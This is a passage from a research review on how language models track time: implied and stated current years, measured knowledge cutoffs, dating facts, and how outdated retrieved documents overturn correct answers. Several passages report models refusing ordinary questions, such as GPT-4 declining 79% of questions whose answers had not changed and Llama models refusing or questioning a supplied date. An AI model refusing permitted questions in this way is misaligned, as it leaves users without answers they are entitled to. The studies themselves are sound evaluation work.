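The low average is less impressive given that all 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The measure also separates the two groups, which is more telling. The models with a 2020 cutoff had implied years of 2019 or 2020, and those with a 2023 cutoff had implied years from 2021 to 2024.

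The implied year seems to come from the wording of the training text. OLMo2's developers trained the open model on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. Between these stages, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. These counts alone implied 2020 for the web collection and 2024 for the curated one.

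*The Other Mind* (2025) reports another sign of a built-in reference point. Larger models rated two years as more similar the further both were from about 2025.

A model with an implied year of 2023 can still give older facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models to complete sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. After instruction training, they declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. The models also chose the wrong tense when a prompt named an event without its year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", they preferred the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, well after the models' cutoff.

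The stated year has a different origin. Instruction training teaches a model to give one consistent year, and the years in the training examples largely determine which one. Before this training, the smaller OLMo2 model gave 2011 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. Afterward, both models consistently gave 2023. The researchers then repeated the smaller model's instruction training with altered examples. When they dropped every example containing a year, the model settled on 2021. When they moved all years forward by 200, it answered 2223.

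The two measures also appear to depend on different internal mechanisms. In the larger OLMo2 model, the researchers found a single direction, in the activations at the last token of the year, that controls the tense of the next verb. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the tense changed to match. They found no such direction in a model with random weights.

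To find which parts of a model determine the year it states, researchers switched off small groups of layers at one token at a time. The parts that mattered differed between the prompts "What is the date today?" and "Current year:", and were often at the first token, even when that word had nothing to do with time. This method didn't find a common mechanism, but one may still exist.

### Changing the current year

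If the two years depend on different mechanisms, changing one may not change the other. The researchers tried to change both years in versions of the smaller OLMo2 model. The table shows how often the model reached the exact target year. A system prompt is a standing instruction a developer places before the conversation, and a weight edit is a calculated change to a small part of the model's weights.

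| Attempt | Stated year on target | Implied year on target |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt that gives the year | 94.6% of 351 years | 1.7% of 351 years |
| Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years | 7 of 8 years | 1 of 8 years |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 8 of 8 years | 0 of 8 years |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 0 of 8 years | 5 of 8 years |

The prompt worked this well on the stated year because the researchers had fine-tuned the model with a year in its system prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the same prompt set the stated year correctly in 50.7% of cases and the implied year in 1.4%.

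Fine-tuning could move the implied year only to targets fairly close to where it started. It reached 2040 when the target was 2041, but ended at 2020 when the target was 1988 and at 2022 when the target was 2223. The weight edit aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. An obvious next step would be to apply both weight edits to the same model.

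The 1.7% figure comes from one small model, and the results for others vary widely:

| Model | Stated year on target | Implied year on target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size may help, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. No prompt reliably moved both years in any of the models. Some developers put today's date in the system prompt, and these results suggest that a model can then state the date correctly but still write about the previous year as if it were in the future.

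### When a model learned something

A model might also keep a trace of the order in which it learned things, which could serve as a rough substitute for dates. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of facts about 16,000 famous people, one set after another. Each person appeared in only one set, and a random string such as "sjdhf" replaced each name so that the model could not draw on what it already knew.

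After training a model on six sets of people with invented names, one set after another, researchers asked it a kind of question that had not appeared in the training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and averaged its activations for each set. Along one direction, the six averages lay in the order of training. Four separate runs with different invented names gave nearly the same direction. A probe could tell people in the first set from people in the sixth more than 90% of the time, including people it had not been fitted on. Sets that the model had learned consecutively were harder to tell apart.

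Several controls support this result. The probe did no better than chance when the model had learned all the sets mixed together, when it had not learned them at all, or when the researchers shuffled the labels. A probe might succeed just because a model is more confident about what it learned last. To check this, the researchers matched early and late examples on measures of confidence and, separately, on the size and spread of the activations. At most positions in the prompt, the probe did about as well as with an unmatched sample of the same size.

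The direction reflects the amount of training as well as its order. When the model trained on an early set again, that set moved to the recent end. A set also moved toward the recent end if the model went through it 15 times instead of five. After 30 more passes through all the sets mixed together, the probe could still tell the first set from the last about 63% of the time, even though the model had by then seen both equally recently.

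A model can learn to report the order in which it learned information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned about two sets of names, one after the other, and trained it further to say which set a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of names left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. It is still unknown whether a model can do this without the extra training, and the researchers do not claim that models use the internal signal of this order in their ordinary answers.

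The signal is also much weaker for a single fact than for a person. In another experiment, two sets included the same people but different questions. A probe identified which set a question came from only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

Even a perfect record of learning order would not show when a fact was true. If the 2015 profile that names Lars Holm as chief executive of Aldine Freight comes near the end of training, after the article about Petra Novak, the model learns the older fact last. When a developer shuffles the training text, learning order is unrelated to document dates. Training on web crawls in date order, as Fabre and colleagues did, would bring learning order closer to document dates, but it would then follow crawl dates rather than document dates.

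It is also unclear whether the result applies to a model's original training as well as to fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect the direction existed before fine-tuning, because it was so similar in every run. But *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that the two kinds of training can leave different traces. In a model with only 70 million parameters, a probe for text memorised during original training did not detect a string the researchers had inserted by fine-tuning.

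### How a year in the question selects an answer

A model that answers "Holm" for 2012 and "Novak" for 2025 has to combine the year with the name of the company. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, traced part of this work to a few attention heads, components that let a token draw information from earlier tokens. They looked for heads that contributed to answers about dated facts, such as a footballer's team in 2004, but not to answers about timeless ones, such as the colour inside a fruit. They then set the output of these heads to zero and measured the average probability of the right answer:

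| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The losses are almost entirely limited to dated facts, which is striking for just one or two heads out of hundreds. But the models kept most of their ability to answer dated questions, so other parts must contribute too.

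The heads also contributed, though less, when the prompt described a year indirectly, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The researchers could correct some wrong answers by taking a head's output from prompts where the model had the year right and adding it to one where it did not. In one example, this changed the model's answer to a question about a president from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year.

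In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give a more complete account of how the year in a prompt reaches the answer. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only facts that a model got right for at least two years with different correct answers.

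The year affects the answer along two paths, one of which goes through the name. When the researchers blocked the name's tokens from using the year, the right answer became less probable. They then ran the prompt for one year and replaced the activations at the name's last token with those from a prompt for another year. In the Ronaldo example, putting the 2010 activations into the 2020 prompt would favour Real Madrid over Juventus. Across the models, the swap strengthened the answer for the inserted year, weakened the answer for the original year, and barely changed the answers for other years.

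By the time the model has processed the name, its activations represent something like "Ronaldo in 2010". Most of the change caused by the year is specific to the person. A general signal for the year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

On the other path, information passes directly from the year to the last token of the prompt. Transferring only this signal from one year's prompt to another's recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in the model's preference between the two answers. The recovery almost disappeared when the researchers froze the feed-forward layers at the last token. These layers process each token separately.

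The effects of the two paths roughly add up. Among questions where at least one path helped on its own, both did in 73% to 82% of cases. Answers about political and other official positions depended more on the path through the name, while answers about sports teams depended more on the direct path. Having two parallel paths would help explain why removing one or two heads did only modest damage in the tests by Park and colleagues.

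All of these prompts put the year before the name. In these models, a token can draw only on the text before it, so the path through the name can't work if the year comes after the name.

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for time-related features in the feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used transcoders, which are networks that stand in for a layer and split its computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 31 features that were active for every year they tested, with descriptions such as "four-digit numbers representing years", and about 40 features for each year from 2020 to 2024. Some of the features for particular years responded to content typical of the period, such as text about the coronavirus pandemic.

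They then suppressed the 31 general features and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answers to dated questions matched its earlier answers. The scores fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.30–0.49. Suppressing 31 random features lowered them only to 0.74–0.83.

With the features suppressed, the model scored lower than it did on the same questions with no year, so it was not simply falling back on the answer it would give without a date. One reason may be that the researchers pushed the features strongly in the opposite direction instead of just switching them off. Suppressing the features in Gemma, or their counterparts in Llama 3.2 1B, did not affect performance on arithmetic and common-sense questions. Suppressing their counterparts in Qwen3-4B had a large effect on those questions, so the features were not purely about time in every model.

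Adding a year through the model's internal features worked less well. Govindan and colleagues took questions that named no year and amplified the features for a chosen year. This closed between a fifth and three fifths of the gap between the model's scores on those questions and its scores when the question named the year. They suggest that the added year may have conflicted with the wording of the question, which still asked about the present. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes a similar way to shift the style and ideas of a model's writing towards another period, which is different from changing the facts it gives.

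### Does each belief carry a date?

None of these studies found a date attached to each belief. The implied and stated years apply to the whole model, so they are the same for Novak's job as for the height of a mountain. The learning-order signal differs between subjects, but it reflects the order of training rather than calendar dates.

The heads, paths and features for particular years come closest to tracking when information was true, because they connect answers to specific years. But in the experiments on them, the question or the researchers supplied the year. The experiments therefore show that a model can get from "Aldine Freight in 2025" to "Novak", but not that it can get from "Novak" to the period in which she held the job.

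A model with these connections could still work out the period indirectly, by answering the question for each year in turn and noting when the name changes. This would require reliable answers for every year and would miss any change after the cutoff. To show that a model stores a date with a belief, researchers would have to read the period from the activations when the prompt contains no date. They would then have to alter the period in the activations and observe a matching change in the model's answer about when the fact was true.

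## Tests of whether models know when a fact was true and how long it lasts

Researchers can also test a model's grasp of time by questioning it without giving it any documents. Some of these tests find when its knowledge ends. Others check whether it can match a fact to the right period, or whether it becomes less confident in a fact as the fact ages.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

*Dated Data* (2024) measures a model's effective cutoff by checking how well the model predicts successive versions of the same pages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues chose 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version and averaged it by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

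The method works because a model best predicts the version that appears most often in its training text, just as it gives Lars Holm a higher probability than Petra Novak if Holm's name appears more often.

Three older models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, best predicted the versions of Wikipedia pages from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training text. RedPajama best predicted versions from mid-2019, although its training text included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The best-predicted month was the same for larger and smaller sizes of the same model, and a sample of 100 pages was enough to find it.

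To explain the gap, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for Wikipedia articles and matched each one to its closest monthly version. They found two causes:

- New crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, partly because other websites copy them. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023.
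- Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions therefore pile up, while the articles in the newest copy usually appear once.

A comparison of two Pythia models supports this account. The standard training set deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times. When the developers removed the repeats, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This also fits Fabre and colleagues' suggestion that repeated old pages hold back models trained on shuffled text.

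An effective cutoff applies only to the source that researchers test. On New York Times articles, the older models' perplexity rose in early 2020, just when their web crawls ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the Wikipedia measurement on five more models to compare it with their estimate from verb tense. The verb-tense estimate came much closer to the end of the training text. The Wikipedia figure can still be correct, because it shows which version of the pages a model fits best, not when its training text ends.

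The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many companies don't release. Checking the causes also requires the training text. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, which develops the open OLMo models, Marone says the team also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify those results.

### Declared and measured cutoffs

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used only models' answers, so they could also test closed models. They had the model DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the events they asked about. A question of this type asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct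 one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

A program then put the scores in date order and looked for breaks, points where the average shifts abruptly. It can find several breaks in one model, and adds one only if this improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The results cover 35 models, including these:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured breaks |
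|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

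The last break often falls within a few months of the developer's stated cutoff date, but for gpt-oss-120b it comes ten months earlier. Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost two years before the measured one.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier breaks may mark separate stages of training. This is doubtful, because the first break falls in February 2023 for 12 of the 35 models, and nine companies developed those 12. It is more likely that the questions became harder around then, or that the companies shared a source of web text that ended at that point.

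Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions before its first break and 47% of those between its two breaks, while its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93. If refusals scored zero, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75 in both periods, so the drop at the first break came from more refusals, not worse answers. The model may have known less about the later period and recognised this, or its training may have made it cautious about recent events.

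A date in the prompt can also trigger refusals. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that some dates in the system prompt lowered two Llama models' scores on ordinary benchmarks by at least ten percentage points. In those runs, 11% to 52% of responses contained a refusal or questioned the date. A cutoff test that counted such responses as wrong would underestimate what the models know.

For newer models, *FinCutBench* (2026) compares the cutoff dates developers state with the measured dates at which the models' financial knowledge ends. The two agree closely for Claude and Gemini models. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. The measured date is February 2025, so a user relying on the later date would overestimate the model's knowledge by five months. For Gemini, the stated and measured dates are both March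 2026. The four Qwen models in the test have no stated cutoff.

### Matching a fact to its period

A model with a recent cutoff can still confuse the dates of older facts. KairosQA tests this with multiple-choice questions that name a year. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test called TimeStress, with 2,003 well-known past facts that each held for more than three years. It checks whether a model gives the answer a higher probability when the question contains a right date than when it contains a wrong one. For example, "Barack Obama" should be more probable after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998.

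The tests covered 18 models from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The five best got 72% to 83% of these comparisons right. A stricter measure counts a fact only if the model gets every comparison for it right. The best model on that measure, Gemma 2 27B, did so for only 6% of the facts.

The 6% figure sounds worse than it is. Each fact has an average of 11 right and 74 wrong dates, spread over three levels of precision, which gives about 270 comparisons per fact. A model with a 99% chance of winning each comparison independently would get a perfect result for only about 7% of facts.

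Ammar Khodja and colleagues examined the errors on facts for which a model won at least 95% of its comparisons. Of the wrong dates that still beat a right one, 9% were far from the period when the fact was true, with a distance from its midpoint of at least three times its length. For Obama's eight-year presidency, that would mean a date before 1989 or after 2037. A fact that was true throughout 2011 was also true in May 2011, but the models did not always carry knowledge from one level of precision to another. In 38% of cases where one of the five most robust models won every comparison for a fact at one level, such as years, it lost at least one at another level, such as months or days.

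Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, had 15 models write out their answers. Some questions named a single day and others a whole period, such as the full term of a chief executive. Others had no valid answer, because the date came before the country, company or career existed, or because it was in 2050. The only correct response was then "Unknown". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models:

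| Model | Single day | Whole period | Date too early | Date in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 75.8 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 78.7 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 56.7 | 22.2 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 36.6 | 95.9 | 98.2 |

Most models did better when the question gave the whole period rather than a single day, perhaps because two dates narrow down the answer more than one. Recognising an impossible date is a separate skill from recalling the fact. Qwen2.5-7B rejected nearly all the impossible dates but answered only a third of the single-day questions correctly, though a general tendency to answer "Unknown" could produce the same pattern. Scores also varied by subject, averaging about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies and 26% for other organisations when the question gave the whole period.

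The wording of the date also affects accuracy. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), six models answered questions that named a year, then the same questions with a phrase such as "5 years ago" instead. GPT-4 lost 30% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B lost 50%. Llama lost 48% when the date was removed altogether, so the relative date did not help it. Moving the year from the end of the question to the front improved scores by 1% to 5%. This fits the finding by Niwa and colleagues that a model's representation of a name can include information from a year only if the year comes first.

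Wallat and colleagues also reversed the questions, for instance asking when Bush was president after asking who was president in 2005. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both the original and the reversed question correctly in only 16.5% of cases. The other five models' scores fell by between 55% and 68% when both answers had to be right. Models that can give the right name for a year therefore often can't give the right period for that name, which they would need to do to tell a user how old a fact is.

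Models do somewhat better at dating single events, at least to the year. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of major events from Wikipedia and the exact day for 56%. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and colleagues, 2024) tested open models on more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024 by comparing the probability each model assigned to a headline when it followed different dates. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, picked the right year 55% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When headlines it had dated correctly were reworded, it still picked the right year only 39% of the time. Its instruction-tuned version scored 44% on the original headlines.

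The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. Reversed questions and reworded dates would still be useful checks on newer models, because a model can score well on ordinary questions but poorly on these.

### Confidence as a fact ages

Dhingra and colleagues found that a model trained with year labels lost confidence faster in facts that tend to change. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, turned this idea into a separate task called fact-duration prediction. They used Wikidata facts with known start and end dates to train a small language model to read a statement and estimate how long it would stay true. For facts behind real search queries, the best version came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always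 guessing the average duration.

They used these estimates to improve calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers five questions about capitals and five about football coaches, with 80% confidence in each answer. When its training ends, four answers in each group are right, so its confidence is accurate. Three years later, four of the capitals are still right but only one of the coaches is. The model still reports 80% confidence, although only half its answers are right.

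Zhang and Choi's rule corrects for this:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(the fact lasts longer than the time since training)

If a coach has a 25% chance of staying for three years, the confidence for each coach drops to 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, which matches one right answer in five. The confidence for capitals stays near 80%. The model still gets only five answers right, but a user can now see which answers to doubt. The last factor corresponds to e^(−λτ) in the exponential model, but a trained model estimates it from the wording of the fact.

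Zhang and Choi tested the rule on 322 questions with answers from both 2018 and 2021. The answer had changed for almost half of them. Of the two systems tested, T5 answered from its weights and DPR looked up passages in Wikipedia. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| System | Right answers for 2021 | Calibration error |
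|---|---|---|
| T5 | 17.4% | 0.265 |
| T5 with adjusted confidence | 17.4% | 0.131 |
| DPR with Wikipedia from 2018 | 17.1% | 0.433 |
| DPR with Wikipedia from 2018 and adjusted confidence | 17.1% | 0.235 |
| DPR with Wikipedia from 2021 | 19.6% | 0.370 |

Adjusting DPR's confidence improved calibration more than updating its documents did, but updating the documents produced slightly more correct answers. The comparison favors the adjustment because DPR made so little use of the newer documents. A better retrieval system might gain much more from them.

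Much of the improvement also came from lowering confidence in general. When Zhang and Choi spread the same total reduction evenly over all the answers, the error fell to 0.180 for T5 and 0.259 for DPR. The duration-based adjustment barely improved either system's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The duration estimates did help decide when to look something up. A combined system consulted the 2021 Wikipedia when a fact had at least an even estimated chance of having changed, and used T5's answer otherwise. It answered 20.5% of the questions correctly while looking up fewer than half of them.

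The rule ignores how long a fact had already been true when training ended, as Zhang and Choi acknowledge. It would treat a four-year term as having four years left even if three had already passed.

They also tried GPT-4, which declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not, so its refusals did little to separate stale facts from current ones. Among the later models tested by Pęzik and colleagues, the share of refusals after the last break ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But those questions concern new events, for which a model has no earlier answer to repeat. Changed facts are harder to catch, and Elbadry and colleagues found that models give many stale answers with high confidence.

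*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) introduces a finer measure based on financial facts. For each period, it compares a model's accuracy on facts it claims to know with its accuracy on facts it claims not to know. If the periods were pooled, a model could look self-aware just by claiming to know everything from 2018 and nothing from 2026. The paper also compares the quarter when accuracy drops with the quarter when the model stops claiming to know the facts. If accuracy drops first, the model is overconfident about the most recent period.

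### When nobody asks about the date

Nearly all of these tests draw attention to time by naming a date, asking for one, or asking whether the model knows the answer. A model can do well on them and still use an outdated fact in a task that never mentions time, such as sending someone a contract.

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often rely on what they know about later events even when told to reason as of an earlier date.

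Pęzik and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a model relies on old information without allowing for change. They asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model answered from older, less protective US standards and expressed no doubt that they were current. In February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff, the EU had set its limit at the level in the question. The model could not have learned the new limit in training, but it could have warned that safety rules change.

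## Tests with outdated documents in the prompt

Retrieval can give a model facts it never learned, but it may also return outdated documents. Several research groups have deliberately put such documents in the prompt to see how models respond.

### Right answers overturned by old documents

*Stale-Document Poisoning* is based on 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

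The researchers asked the model each question twice, first without a document and then with one line of outdated evidence, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2019" followed by the old recommendation. They counted an answer as poisoned if the model had been right without the line and was no longer right with it. Each line came from a dated official source but was far shorter than a real guideline, which would contain more clues to its age.

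On medical questions, the outdated line changed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers to wrong ones (16 of 53), and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's (19 of 51). The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The lower rates better measure the problem, because a model that gives the old answer after that instruction is following the prompt.

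The rates were mostly lower in the other three subjects:

| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

In this table, the prompts with the instruction also labelled the old document "most current". On the medical questions, that false label made no detectable difference when the prompt included the instruction.

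Larger models did no better. With the instruction, one outdated line overturned 91% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct medical answers. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without a document. An outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. This test probably included the instruction too, so it shows that good knowledge doesn't protect a model told to trust its documents, but not how often GPT-5.5 would be misled under neutral wording.

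The researchers also replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones and kept the instruction. None of the six models changed a right answer to a wrong one, and with the current documents they corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong answers. The harm from the outdated documents therefore came from their recommendations, not from the presence of a document in the prompt.

A model may recognise that a document is outdated and still answer wrongly when given it. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements "superseded", though it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the documentation, it answered wrongly on 35 of the 53 questions it had got right without a document.

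### The same evidence before and after it expired

An outdated document and a current one make different recommendations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. The researchers therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources clearly showed when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave the model the old evidence for each reversal twice, once with an evaluation date before the change and once with a date after it. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the model chose between the old and the new answer.

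In one version, the model saw only the dates. In two others, the prompt also gave the validity boundary, in a sentence in one and in a small table in the other. The figures below are the drop, in percentage points, in the share of old answers once the evidence had expired. A perfect model would score 100.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
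| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The two large models switched answers almost perfectly when given the boundary and hardly at all when given only the dates. The researchers conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates.

That conclusion is a little unfair, because models can't work out the answer from the dates alone. Suppose a prompt contains a March 2024 article that names Petra Novak as chief executive of Aldine Freight, and gives today's date as September 2026. Those two dates don't show that Daniel Osei took over on 1 July 2026. The model must already have information about the change, or treat the gap of two and a half years as a reason for doubt.

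Stating the boundary also makes the task much easier. If the prompt says that the article applies until 30 June 2026 and offers "Novak" and "Osei" as answers, the model only has to compare two dates and pick the other name, without knowing anything about Osei. The experiment is still useful for building retrieval systems because it shows that large models will act on a validity boundary if the system provides one.

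To find out how the evaluation date affects the answer, the researchers copied activations between prompts. For each model, they used up to 20 pairs of prompts that differed only in this date and for which the model already preferred the right answer on both dates. They copied the activations at the date's tokens from the prompt in which the evidence was valid into the one in which it had expired. This multiplied the odds of the old answer by about 2,500 in Llama-3.1-70B and by even more in Qwen2.5-72B. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Copying the activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, changed almost nothing.

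The size of this effect isn't surprising, because the researchers made the swap at the first layer, where replacing the activations of the only words that differ is nearly the same as typing in the other date. The layer at which the effect reaches the last token, from which the model produces its answer, is more informative. In Llama, three quarters of the effect had arrived by layer 39 of 80, and in Qwen, four fifths by layer 63 of 80. A few attention heads carried part of it. These heads also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or decided whether a number was above a threshold, so the models seem to use a general comparison mechanism to handle a validity boundary.

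### When a model uses the wrong date

Models sometimes react strongly to a date that should not matter. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models with two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of its text and a "collection date", the day a program fetched it. In one example, the version from August 2024 lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version from July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question is which team he played for on 16 July 2025.

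The researchers then swapped the two collection dates, so that the newer version was marked as collected on 16 July and the older one on 17 July in one prompt, and the reverse in the other. The right answer is the Bruins either way, because fetching an old page later doesn't update it. Across 595 pages, five open models gave the right answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version's collection date matched the date in the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. On a smaller set of pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were explicitly told not to choose by collection date.

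The swap did the most harm when the collection dates were on or near the date in the question, and much less when both were far from it. But the models didn't simply use the version with the nearest date. For example, the swap had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B when one collection date was closer to the question's date but neither matched it exactly. When Oh and colleagues let Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering, its loss fell from 30 points to 11. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so this may be mainly a weakness of smaller models that answer without reasoning first. Most of the models in *Stale-Document Poisoning* are also older, and its comparison of dates with stated boundaries would be worth repeating on the newest ones. Developers who use small models should be cautious about putting crawl dates in the prompt.

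### Old and current passages side by side

A search often returns an outdated passage together with the current one. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested this with 10,000 questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave today's date and each passage's date of last modification, and told the model to prefer the newest information. The table shows the share of right answers when the model received three passages, one of which was current:

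| Model | Other two merely on a similar subject | One of the other two outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 54% |

An outdated passage was therefore much more harmful than an irrelevant one, even though the prompt also contained the right answer and dates the model could use to choose between passages. The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect depended on the model. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B scored 90% when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42% and 70% in the same two orders.

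*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) uses invented company documents in which only the date shows that a figure is outdated. Three small models answered 11% to 18% of the questions correctly when given five documents. The document sets also included false and irrelevant documents, so the scores don't measure how many errors the outdated ones caused.

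### Ranking documents by age

It would be better to keep outdated documents out of the prompt, but many search systems select documents by the similarity between their embeddings and the question's, which hardly helps to tell an old version from a new one. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a policy's time limit changes from 30 to 60 days, and both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit.

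A common remedy is to give newer documents extra points. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses this formula by default:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The recency part starts at 0.3 and halves every 14 days. Suppose a correct document is a year old and has a similarity of 0.80, while a less relevant one is a day old and has a similarity of 0.60:

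| Document | Similarity part | Recency part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year old | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| One day old | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The less relevant document wins easily. In fact, any day-old document with a similarity of at least 0.40 would beat the correct one.

The formula also fails among older documents. After three months, the recency part falls to about 0.003. A guideline from last year and the five-year-old guideline it replaced both get almost nothing for recency, so the ranking again depends on similarity alone.

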